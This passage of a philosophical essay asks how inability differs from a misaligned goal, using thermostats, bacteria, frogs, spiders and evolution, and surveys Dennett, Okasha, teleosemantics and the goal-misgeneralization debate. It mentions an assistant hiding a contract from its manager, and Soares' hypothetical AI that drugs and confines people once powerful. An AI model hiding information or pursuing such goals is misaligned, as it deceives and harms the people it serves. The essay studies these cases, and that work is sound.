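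The account handles the study and the kitchen less well. An observer who ignores inner structure sees two rooms that stay close to 16 degrees and will attribute the same purpose to both thermostats. The heater with a fixed cut-out also counts as purposeful, since its own warmth eventually turns it off, but the account gives no way to separate mistake from aim in its failure. And because the account requires signals from the goal, it is unclear whether a torpedo hunting for a ship that isn't there is behaving purposefully.

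### McCarthy's thermostats and Searle's objection

McCarthy wanted a vocabulary for these finer distinctions. Early in his essay, he asks when it is legitimate to say that a machine knows someone wants a reservation to Boston and can provide it, but won't. Saying this rules out ignorance and inability, so the only explanation left is what the machine wants.

He answers that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict or repair the machine. He ascribes one goal to the simple thermostat, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even one about whether the heat is on. Describing a faulty sensor requires a slightly richer scheme, with one belief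 about what the temperature is and another about what it should be.

McCarthy gives an example from his own house. The upstairs was too hot, and he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the flow of hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck, and the system had no way of knowing that the attempt had failed. It could physically have worked around the problem by shutting everything down until the house cooled, as the family eventually did, but it had neither the knowledge nor the will to do so.

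He also considers a thermostat with cut wires, like the one in the hall. He would still say that it knows the room is too cold, because this helps whoever has to fix it. This is justified because people can distinguish a broken temperature control system from a collection of parts. That distinction seems to come from what the device is for, and so from its makers and owner.

Different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour. To choose between them, McCarthy asks that the beliefs be as few as possible, be fairly consistent, change in reasonable ways, and make the machine's behaviour rational given its goals. He compares this to breaking a cipher. Nobody proves that a solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. The behaviour of the heaters in the study and the kitchen is like a very short message. They switch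 on at 15 degrees and off at 17, which fits "wants 16 degrees" and "wants 20 degrees but believes it is four degrees warmer than it is" equally well.

The most famous attack on this way of talking is *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), which argues that running the right program is never enough to give a machine a mind. Searle takes McCarthy's remark about thermostats literally. He argues that if a thermostat has beliefs in the sense that people do, then so do telephones and adding machines, and "now the mind is everywhere". In his view, a science of the mind should explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, so a theory that attributes beliefs to all of them has failed. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or hesitant, and he thinks a thermostat is not a candidate for having them.

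He openly asserts this without argument, but he does explain why people talk about thermostats as they do. Tools are extensions of their users' purposes, so people naturally describe the tools as if they had those purposes themselves. This explanation is plausible for the kitchen, where the guest wanted 16 degrees, the owner wants 20, and the dial only records the temperature one of them chose.

In his reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy argues that only some systems are best described as having beliefs, and that thermostats are sometimes among them. If an adult tells a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child learns how to turn off the furnace without learning any engineering. McCarthy includes thermostats in a theory of belief for the same reason that 0 and 1 are included in the number system.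 Nobody would need numbers if sets never had more than one member, but leaving out 0 and 1 would make the theory of numbers worse.

McCarthy's preference for ascribing few beliefs answers the charge that minds would be everywhere, since under it a stone has none. It does not answer Searle's demand that the difference between minds and other things lie in the things themselves. A child may need to talk about what the thermostat thinks, while an engineer does not, and it would be strange if whether the thermostat had beliefs depended on who was describing it.

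### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, tries to show that usefulness in prediction can be an objective matter. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses its composition and the laws of physics. The *design stance* assumes that it will work as its makers intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The *intentional stance* has four steps:

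1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants, in the light of what it believes.

Dennett claims that any system really has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that nothing more is required. He excludes objects such as a lectern, which could be described as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its desires to match, so the method adds no predictive power.

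He uses a story about Martians who can predict people particle by particle to answer the worry that belief would then depend on who is watching. The Martians would foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors. But if they never treated people as agents, they would not notice that countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it, so the stance's success is not up to the person who chooses to take it.

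An observer who takes the intentional stance starts by assuming that an agent believes and wants what it should, so Dennett has to account for error separately. A false belief has to be explained by its origin, usually in other beliefs that are true. For example, someone falsely believes that there is a snake on a barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one. Strange or harmful desires also need an explanation. If the agent is not fully rational, the observer starts from ideal rationality and revises downwards. If the system is physically damaged, the stance may stop working, and the observer has to go back to the system's design or physics.

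In the house, the intentional stance works best when we know what happened to the thermostat. A candle under the sensor explains why one thermostat "thinks" a cold room is hot, and the guest explains the dial setting in the kitchen. For the cut wire, we switch to the design stance. But when a room stays at 16 degrees and we know neither what happened to its thermostat nor where the dial is set, two interpretations predict equally well. Dennett accepts that when rival interpretations do equally well, there may be no fact about which beliefs and desires the system has, and he counts this as an objective fact about the system.

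On Dennett's account, observers can treat an object as an agent before finding any representation in it. When the intentional stance works for the object, they then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. A state counts as a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of a system that already counts as an agent. Dennett is still willing to say that a thermostat has a minimal representation of the world, and that there is "no magic moment" between it and a person.

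As a thermostat becomes more sophisticated, an interpreter has less freedom to decide what its states are about. Dennett calls the ordinary thermostat a degenerate case. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and with different attachments the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without rebuilding it, until there is practically only one thing that its states could be about.

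These additions would also help with the study, because with several sources of information, a false belief and a wrong goal start to produce different behaviour. If the sensor reads 20 degrees but everyone in the room is shivering, a thermostat whose goal is 20 has a reason to discount the reading and turn up the heat, while one whose goal is 16 does not.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that the ordinary thermostat should not qualify. He proposes a *unity condition*, under which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that no single mechanism covers. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, and does nothing else to get food, then the chemical explains all its feeding behavior. An animal that gets food in many different ways, in response to many signs, has to be described in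 terms of getting food, because its movements have nothing else in common.

Bennett allows for mistakes by including situations that resemble, to the animal's senses, ones in which it could get food. A frog that snaps at a piece of bark still fits the pattern if the bark looks enough like a fly. But a thermostat has one kind of input and one kind of output, and a single rule already connects them, so attributing a desire to it would not unify anything. A Bayesian method for comparing agents with mere devices treats the thermostat as borderline instead. Dennett's improved version, which can detect cold in several ways and respond to it in several ways, would be a much better candidate for having a desire under Bennett's condition.

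### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, which can be tested by experiment. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise its profits would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, so it counts as an agent.

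Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so that is the better choice. If an experimenter alters the ice so that the mouse moves as it chooses with probability only 0.25, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.3, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left. In a further experiment, getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

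The experimenter replaces the thermostat's heater with a cooler. The thermostat turns the cooler on when the room gets too cold, which makes the room colder still, and it never changes its rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent on its own, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They suggest that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They say the same about most game-playing programs trained by trial and error, which stop adapting when training ends.

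If they are right, the low dial setting in the kitchen is not the thermostat's own misaligned goal. The goals belong to a larger system that includes people, one of whom turned the dial down. But this conclusion depends on what the model includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model leaves out a decision but includes its effects, their procedure labels the effects as decisions. A model that omits the designer can therefore make the thermostat look like the source of the decision.

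The test also has trouble telling a system without a goal from one that cannot learn. People who keep turning up a heater that now cools the room still want to be warm, but don't know that the heater has changed. To deal with this, Kenton and colleagues require that the system be aware of the change, and their proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change. A thermostat cannot find out which way its heater works, so the test leaves open the question it was supposed to settle, whether the thermostat is unable to pursue its goal or has none.

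Passing the test is more informative than failing it. A thermostat could be designed to reverse its rule if the room keeps getting colder while the device it controls is on. If its heater were replaced with a cooler, it would then switch to turning the cooler off in a cold room and on in a hot one. Its rule would have changed but its set point would not, which is good evidence, from behaviour alone, that it has something like a goal apart from its rule.

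Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or a no. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a score. They consider agents at every level of competence at a proposed goal, from hopeless to perfect, each behaving as randomly as its level allows. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these agents predicts the system than random guessing. A mouse with two directions to choose from scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if it always goes towards the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it moves at random. An incompetent agent can still have a goal, though its behaviour provides less evidence of it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, so the score does not distinguish a self-defeating agent from a successful one with the opposite goal.

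MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal that it cannot affect. By this measure, the hall thermostat has no goal of warming the room while its wire is cut, so its failure to warm the room is no longer a failure to achieve its goal. The bedroom thermostat also scores zero if the goal is to reach exactly 20 degrees, which no pattern of switching could achieve there, but not if the goal is to get as close as possible. One could calculate the score for an imaginary hall with an intact wire, but that requires first deciding that the cut wire is a defect in the means, which is the kind of decision the score was supposed to help with.

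### A dilemma for the thesis

The thermostat is a hard case for the thesis that the distinction between inability and a misaligned goal requires an internal representation of goals. A dial set to 20 seems to be such a representation, since it stands for a room at 20°C and helps cause the switching that produces one. If that is enough, the requirement is so easy to meet that a car's cruise control meets it, and the thesis gives no reason to look for anything more elaborate inside a neural network before calling it misaligned. If the dial does not count, the owner has still told four faults apart in a device with no representation of a goal, and a defender of the thesis has to say that the kitchen's dial is wrong only relative to what the owner wants.

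Someone who accepts the dial as a representation can reply that a requirement may be real even if it is easy to meet. The marble and the fixed cut-out fail it, and in those cases nobody could say whether the fault was a mistake or an aim. The thermostat cannot predict or plan, and those abilities are what make a misaligned goal dangerous. Ngo and colleagues, however, define a goal in a way that requires choosing behaviour by predicting its results, so the dial would not be enough for them.

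Someone who denies that the dial is a representation can build on Searle. Suppose the thermostat in the study is digital. It stores the number 20 as its set point, and its sensor also produces the number 20 when the room is at 16 degrees. The fault can be described in two ways. One is that the sensor reads too high. But since 20 regularly goes with 16 degrees in this device, one could equally say that "20" stands for 16 degrees, so the reading is correct and the set point is wrong. The first description is better only because the makers and the owner read the numbers as degrees Celsius. On this view, the thermostat's goal and belief both depend on how people interpret its numbers.

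The best reply on behalf of the thermostat is that a misaligned goal is always wrong relative to somebody's intention. An assistant who hides a contract is misaligned only because the manager wants to see it, and nobody concludes that the assistant has no goal. So the position of the kitchen's dial could still be a goal even though it is wrong by the owner's standard. This reply is convincing about the word "wrong", but it leaves open what makes the stored number stand for one temperature and not another. For that, Dennett would need to give the thermostat the eye, the ear and the knowledge of geography, each of which makes it harder to read "20" as 16 degrees.

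Renumbering can turn the false belief of the thermostat in the study into a wrong goal, but it cannot change the diagnosis in the bedroom. However one reads the numbers there, the temperature reading is below the set point, the switch is on and the heater is at full output. Setting aside perverse planners, it is therefore easy to establish that a thermostat lacks the means to reach its set point, with or without a representation of the goal. It is much harder to tell whether it has a false belief or a wrong goal, and having a separate dial is only part of what that requires.

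## Bacteria and other simple organisms: error, inability or no goal

A thermostat's dial stands for 20°C partly because people built it and read it that way. Nobody built bacteria or labelled their parts, so if a bacterium has a goal, the goal does not come from a designer. Bacteria are also simple enough for biologists to explain, almost molecule by molecule, why one swims where it does.

### How E. coli climbs a gradient

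*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, collects where certain sugars and amino acids are most concentrated. It gets there without working out which way to go. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes the chemistry, and *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives measurements of the movement:

1. The cell runs. It has six to eight flagella, stiff spiral threads that it rotates. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a fairly straight line, for about one second on average.
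2. The cell tumbles. When the flagella turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell turns on the spot for about a tenth of a second. It then runs off in a new, largely random direction.
3. The cell senses. Receptors on its surface bind the attractive chemical, which makes an enzyme called CheA less active. CheA's job is to activate a protein, CheY, that causes tumbling. A rise in the chemical therefore leads to fewer tumbles and longer runs.
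4. The cell adapts. Two other enzymes add methyl groups to the receptors or remove them, and within seconds this brings CheA back towards its usual activity. The methyl groups serve as a record of how much of the chemical there was a few seconds ago, and the cell responds to the difference between then and now.

Suppose a cell swims at 30 micrometres per second in a narrow tube and starts runs up and down the gradient equally often. If its runs last 1.5 seconds on the way up and 1 second on the way down, each pair of runs takes it 45 micrometres up and 30 down, a net gain of 15. A much longer memory would not help, because collisions with water molecules can turn a running cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds, and an older comparison would be about a direction the cell is no longer swimming in.

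No part of this mechanism clearly stands for a goal. The methyl groups stand for a past concentration, so they belong to whatever world model the cell has. CheA's usual activity looks more like a set point, because the cell restores it after each disturbance. But it sets how often the cell tumbles when nothing is changing, and doesn't correspond to any amount of sugar. Unlike a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with a target, E. coli compares the current concentration with a recent one. According to *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics*, one or two equations can often describe the signalling that governs the cell's movement, although some detailed models use as many as 158.

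The cell goes up the gradient because the chemical suppresses tumbling. If an engineer reversed this connection, the cell would swim away from sugar, and we could equally well say that it had a new goal or that its steering was broken. Similarly, a mutant without the receptor for the amino acid serine can't detect serine, but that receptor also made serine attractive to it. As in the heater with a fixed cut-out, one part serves both functions. Simple inability is still easy to recognise, since a cell without flagella can't swim to anything.

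E. coli also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot digest, because its receptors respond to a molecule's shape rather than its food value. A cell that steered by the state of its own metabolism, like the simulated cells in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, would not do this. The behaviour is a mistake only if the cell's goal is to reach food rather than molecules of that shape.

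### A compass in the wrong hemisphere

Some aquatic bacteria contain chains of tiny magnetic crystals, called magnetosomes, which align the cell with the Earth's magnetic field like a compass needle. *Flagella and Swimming Behavior of Marine Magnetotactic Bacteria* explains that the field points downward in the Northern Hemisphere and upward in the Southern. Northern bacteria mostly swim north along it and southern bacteria mostly swim south, so both go down, away from the oxygen near the surface.

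In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske looked for a natural case of error in bacteria of this kind, for which oxygen is deadly. A northern bacterium moved to the Southern Hemisphere still swims north, which now takes it up towards the oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can also steer it towards oxygen.

One could say that the bacterium is mistaken, because it is seeking oxygen-free water and its magnets misrepresent where that water is. One could also call it incapable, since it has no other way to find such water. Or perhaps it is only swimming north, as it always has, which used to be safe.

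Dretske thought that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. But he saw that this leaves open whether the bacterium's magnets represent oxygen-free water or magnetic north, because they helped its ancestors by indicating the first, and did so by indicating the second. A second detector would not help much. If the bacterium also avoided light, one could still say that its inner state stood for "north or dim". Dretske therefore proposed that only a creature that can keep learning new signs of the same thing represents that thing and not its signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports Barry Loewer's objection that learning stops at death, so the list of signs that any creature learns is still finite. The proposal also implies that senses which work from birth can never be in error, and Dretske later dropped it as a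 condition for having content at all.

Unlike Dretske's bacteria, many real magnetotactic bacteria also sense oxygen. *Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria* describes two ways in which they combine the senses. "Axial" cells use the field only as a line to swim along. They turn round when the change in oxygen shows that they are leaving the layer that suits them, so reversing the field does not disrupt them. "Polar" cells swim in one fixed direction along the field while oxygen is above an upper threshold, and turn back when it falls below a lower one. In the wrong hemisphere, a polar cell in oxygen-rich water swims up and keeps going because the oxygen never falls.

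Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026), in *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, measured the effect of such a mismatch. They grew *Magnetospirillum gryphiswaldense* for at least ten generations in tubes with more oxygen at the top, under a magnetic field that imitated that of the northern or southern hemisphere. They then put the cells in thin glass tubes open to oxygen at one end only. This species gathers in a band where the oxygen level is 1–2% of that at the surface. When the field was opposite to the one the cells had grown in, the band's peak was 70–75% fainter than for cells grown in the matching field. Mutants without magnets formed good bands whichever way the field pointed, and clearly outperformed the mismatched cells.

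An earlier experiment that Weigel and Pfeiffer recount is evidence against the idea that such cells simply aim for north. In a drop of water without oxygen, the cells swam to the opposite side from usual, and when oxygen returned they immediately swam back. Weigel and Pfeiffer propose a model, still largely untested, in which north-seeking and south-seeking cells respond to oxygen in the same way and differ only in the orientation of their magnets. If they are right, the oxygen level at which a cell turns back and the direction in which it sets out can vary separately, like a thermostat's set point and its sensor error. It then makes sense to say that a displaced cell has the usual goal but is wrong about how to get there, which is a capability limitation. Dretske's simpler bacterium has only a magnet, so there are no such grounds for choosing between an error and a different goal.

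The population can correct the error even if a single cell cannot. Most cells in the cultures were suited to the field within about ten generations. Nobody yet knows how much of this change comes from the few well-suited cells outgrowing the rest, and how much from individual cells switching.

### A goal whose object is missing

Biologists routinely describe such behaviour in terms of goals. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) examines what these descriptions could mean, starting with three twentieth-century accounts.

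The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process has a goal if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint, where it stops. He used "program" mainly to mean instructions in DNA, though he allowed for "open" programs that learning can modify. The program exists before the process begins, so the account doesn't require a future state to cause a present one.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed but has no goal, and that people recognise goals without seeing any program. He developed the feedback account of purpose, which looks for goals in behaviour instead. His two main marks of a goal are *plasticity*, the ability to reach the same end by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistence*, the ability to compensate for disturbances along the way. His example is the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%.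 He added a condition to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. E. coli does well on both marks. It finds its way up a gradient from any starting point, and *Grounding cognition* notes that it does so across concentrations spanning five orders of magnitude.

Andrew Woodfield, another philosopher, thought that having a goal means, at its core, wanting something, and that people extend the idea to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied that a tadpole's development into a frog has a goal, although nothing in the tadpole's genes resembles a desire to be a frog.

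Okasha thinks that Nagel's criticism of Mayr confuses how people recognise a goal with what makes something a goal. He argues against behavioural accounts in general with the example of a salmon returning from the sea to the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. The salmon is still looking for the stream, but no route leads there and the stream cannot provide any feedback. An account that infers an animal's goal from the result it tends to achieve has no result to use here. Yet this is a clear case of inability, because the salmon has a goal that the drying of the stream has made impossible to reach.

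A defender of behavioural accounts can reply that the salmon would swim up the stream and stop if the stream were there. But it might also stop in another stream with the same smell, so this hypothetical behaviour doesn't settle whether its goal is a place, a smell or somewhere to spawn. Okasha concedes that hypothetical behaviour may help a little, but thinks it is better to look for the goal inside the animal than to rely on behaviour.

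He has two further reasons. The first is that the processes people call goal-directed have little in common outwardly. A biologist can't use knowledge of how a salamander regrows a leg to explain how a salmon finds its stream. The second is that people's purposeful behaviour often lacks persistence, since they get distracted, change their minds and give up. It still counts as purposeful because it comes from a mental representation of a goal. So if goal-directed processes are a single kind of thing, they must share something internal. Mayr's program is a poor candidate, because genes respond too much to their surroundings to be a fixed set of instructions. Okasha thinks the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the goal, consciously or not, and helps to produce the behaviour. His example works like a thermostat with a set point.

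Okasha concludes that if no such state turns up, people are projecting goals onto nature. Psychologists have found that even young children see purposes where there are none. A firefly's mating display and an immune system's response may have nothing in common except that both look goal-directed to us.

This is close to the thesis that a misaligned goal requires an internal representation, but Okasha is asking whether everything biologists call goal-directed belongs to one kind. It may not, and the salmon could still have a goal while the tadpole only seems to have one. Salmon remember the smell of their home stream, and that memory could represent what they are looking for. E. coli also has a memory, but only of where it has just been.

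An animal's goal can differ from the function of its behaviour, meaning the benefit for which the behaviour evolved. The philosopher Larry Wright used the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. He argued that experiments with artificial lights can show that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, but he thought the function was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha accepts the distinction but says the function is more likely to be avoiding predators. If someone shines a lamp into the water at night, the plankton may sink even though no fish are nearby. Sinking then achieves their goal without protecting them from predators. Okasha adds that the distinction is less clear when achieving the goal brings about the benefit. If finding food keeps an animal alive, evolution favoured both finding food and surviving, and which one we call the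 function is partly a matter of convention.

### What the frog is snapping at

If having a goal requires a state that represents it, something must make the state represent that goal and not another. According to a family of theories called *teleosemantics*, what a state represents depends on evolved functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral hearts to spread, so pumping is its function. A diseased heart still has that function when it can no longer pump. Similarly, an inner state can have the function of corresponding to something and fail to do so, so these theories can explain error without referring to anyone's intentions.

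The standard test case is a frog that flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond these things are mostly flies, but a frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter rolls past. The theories disagree about what the frog's visual state represents:

- Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the state. The frog's prey-catching system helped its ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so the state represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is in error.
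- Karen Neander looks at what the visual system evolved to respond to. It cannot detect nutrients, so it can't have evolved to respond to them. The state represents something small, dark and moving, and the frog has seen the pellet correctly.
- Nicholas Agar combines the two. The state represents small, dark, moving food.

Nicholas Shea also keeps evolved functions, but requires in addition that a representation carry information about what it represents.

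Critics say Millikan's answer should be far more specific. A fly did an ancestral frog no good if it was infected or if a crow was standing nearby, so perhaps the state represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Neander's answer fits better with how scientists explain vision, in which the brain first registers a thing's visible features. It also leaves room for error, because a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs. But it is a theory of perception and isn't meant to identify what the frog wants. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that no existing account solves the problem and offers a version of teleosemantics based on explanation.

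The choice between these answers determines whether catching the pellet shows an inability or a misaligned goal. If the frog was after food, it mistook the pellet for food, which is a capability limitation. If it was after small, dark, moving things, it got what it was after, but its goal is a poor match for its needs. Under both descriptions, the frog has a representation.

David Papineau applies teleosemantics directly to desires. On his theory, what someone desires is the effect that the desire evolved to produce. This gives an odd result for someone who wants sex but not babies, since the desire for sex evolved because it led to babies. The theory also has trouble with desires that never helped anyone survive, such as the desire to smoke.

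Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to make a similar objection to Millikan. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, because the absence of snorf is what made the state useful. Pietroski finds this absurd, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

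Millikan accepts the consequence. The philosopher Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't rationally explain why a kimu walks towards the flag, unless kimu can't tell where the snorf are when something red is near them. On Millikan's reading, a kimu at the flag has a good goal and a false belief, while on Pietroski's it has the goal it always had, which no longer keeps it safe. Evolution alone can't settle the disagreement, because both agree about how the brain state evolved.

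### A spider's plan and a cell's knowledge

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often taking a long detour during which they lose sight of the prey. Before it sets out, a *Portia* appears to scan the ground carefully and plan a route. Okasha cites the psychologist Louise Barrett, who argues that the spider follows a rule of thumb about which way to move, based on whether it sees horizontal lines, and that this rule leads it along a good route without any planning. If so, attributing beliefs and desires to the spider would be anthropomorphic and would hide how the behaviour works.

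The rule does not explain everything *Portia* does. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, describe an experiment in which each spider began on top of a tower on a platform surrounded by water. From there it could see two boxes, one with dead prey spiders and one with bits of leaf, and a separate walkway to each. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down and walk directly away from the prey to the start of the right walkway. Once the spider had left the tower, the experimenters emptied both boxes. Still, 251 spiders took the walkway that had led to the prey, and 15 took the other. Each had only one trial and no training. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports a similar experiment with fifteen species of jumping spider, all of which chose the right route more often than chance.

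A rule about horizontal lines could guide the scanning, but the spider has to remember the result on the way down, though it might remember only a direction. Another experiment suggests that the spiders also remember the prey. Experimenters let a *Portia* get ready to attack, hid the prey behind a shutter for 90 seconds and then raised the shutter. The spiders were less likely to attack if a different kind of prey had replaced the first, but not if the same kind was facing another way. Cross and colleagues conclude that the spiders hold a representation of their prey in memory. If so, Barrett's rule describes part of how *Portia* chooses a route, and it was premature to infer from the rule that the spider has no representation of what it is after.

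Some biologists credit even very simple organisms with a kind of mind. Dennis Bray argues that single cells have "knowledge" of their surroundings. Michael Levin ranks agents by how far their goals extend in space and time, which puts a bacterium and a person far apart on the same scale. *The cognitive cell* traces such ideas back more than a century and quotes Karl Popper's remark, only slightly in jest, that "from the amoeba to Einstein is just one step".

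Part of the case rests on what bacteria can do. *Grounding cognition* describes the receptors and proteins that steer E. coli as a control mechanism that makes decisions. The mechanism responds to the cell's energy supply and to nearby bacteria, as well as to surrounding chemicals. Okasha does not dismiss these arguments, but he doubts that the states involved are mental representations. He also notes that a clever experiment can often make intelligent-looking behaviour seem rather stupid.

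The case also depends on what living things are. Under one definition in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, a system is cognitive if what it senses triggers actions that keep it viable. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* reports the related view that goals arise in any system that acts to maintain itself. On this view, the bacterium that swims up into the oxygen fails by its own standard because it dies, unlike a thermostat, which is wrong only by someone else's standard.

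This is an attractive answer to the question of whose standard counts, and it doesn't need a represented goal. But if survival is an organism's only goal, everything that shortens its life must be an inability, and no organism could have a goal that conflicts with its own survival. People who risk their lives for a cause seem to have such goals.

### Evolution and the goal that primates never had

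Natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes. *Inclusive genetic fitness* is roughly how well an organism spreads its genes, whether through its own offspring or those of its relatives. Writers on AI often compare evolution to a training process, with fitness as the intended goal. Humans evolved under that process and then invented contraception, which looks like goal misgeneralization.

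Soares (2023), in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, objects to the term. He compares two AI systems that both make people happy in training by telling jokes and buying flowers:

- One cares about "making people happy", but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks people in separate cells and fills them with opiates.
- The other never cared about happiness. Its behaviour came from a balance of other desires, such as for energy and memory, which happened to make people happy in training. Once it is more powerful, the balance shifts and happiness drops out.

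An engineer has to correct the concept in the first system, but has to get the second to care about a single concept at all. Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is misleading for both and worse for the second, which resembles our ancestors. A primate that invents condoms hardly had an idea of genetic fitness and was not pursuing what little it had, so it has not extended that idea in a strange direction.

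Steven Byrnes replied that he uses "misgeneralization" differently. For him, how a system generalized is just how it acts in situations other than the ones where it received rewards, whatever happens inside it. The "mis-" means only that the programmer wanted something else, as when someone says her software did the wrong thing. Another reader thought the term still implied that there was one natural, correct way to generalize, and proposed "malgeneralization". A third defended the term on behavioural grounds, arguing that it is the goal an observer ascribes to a system to predict it that generalizes badly, and nobody has to claim that the system represents that goal. An image classifier trained on huskies in snow may turn out to have been detecting snow, and one can say it misgeneralized the concept of a husky without supposing it ever had the concept.

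Other readers questioned the two cases. One thought a single wrong concept and a mixture of desires differ only in degree, since both systems have the wrong goal. Another said the system with the opiates does well on the objective its makers gave it, so the fault is in the objective and not in how the system generalized.

Separating *revealed goals* from *internal goals* resolves much of this disagreement. A revealed goal is what an outside observer can say a thing is "for", given that a process of growth or selection produced and sustained it. In this sense, even a spreading ice crystal has the goal of spreading. An internal goal is one that an agent represents in its own world model, so the model limits which internal goals it can have. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat, but it can't want a job, because it has no concept of one. Primates have the revealed goal of spreading their genes,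 but their internal goals include food, sex, company and status, which used to lead to descendants more reliably than they do now.

Revealed goals are useful to biologists, who often explain behaviour by treating an organism as if it were trying to maximise its fitness. Okasha argues that this works only while the organism's traits serve the same end. His example is an ant infected with a parasite, the lancet liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and so allow the fluke to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging promotes its own fitness, but its climbing promotes the fluke's. A biologist who insisted on a single goal for the whole ant would have to call the climbing an error, even though it succeeds for the fluke.

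Some people who compare evolution with AI training reply that evolution hardly failed with humans. There are more than eight billion of us, so whatever our ancestors were pursuing has spread their genes very well. This is a fair point about the results so far, but it has no bearing on whether anyone was aiming to spread genes.

A couple who use contraception can have children but choose not to. If evolution had intended anything, they would be misaligned with it. They represent the goals that make them misaligned, such as enjoying each other's company or having a quiet house. They don't represent fitness, but the thesis about representation requires only that a misaligned system represent the goal it has, rather than the intended one.

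## The rat and the devalued food: a behavioural test for a represented goal

Unlike a couple using contraception, a rat can't say why it does what it does, so psychologists need another way to find out whether it presses a lever to get food. One method, called *outcome devaluation*, is to make the food unattractive and then see whether the rat still works for it. This can provide evidence that an animal represents a goal, without anyone having to look inside the animal.

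### What a rat might learn at a lever

In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a string or pressing a lever. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2008) describes how the cats first clawed and bit at everything, then escaped faster and faster over repeated trials. Thorndike concluded that they did not understand what the lever did. In his view, a satisfying result strengthens the connection between a stimulus, such as the inside of the box, and a response, such as pressing the lever, but the animal does not learn about the result. A rat that learned in this way would press the lever because it was in front of it, without any internal representation of the food.

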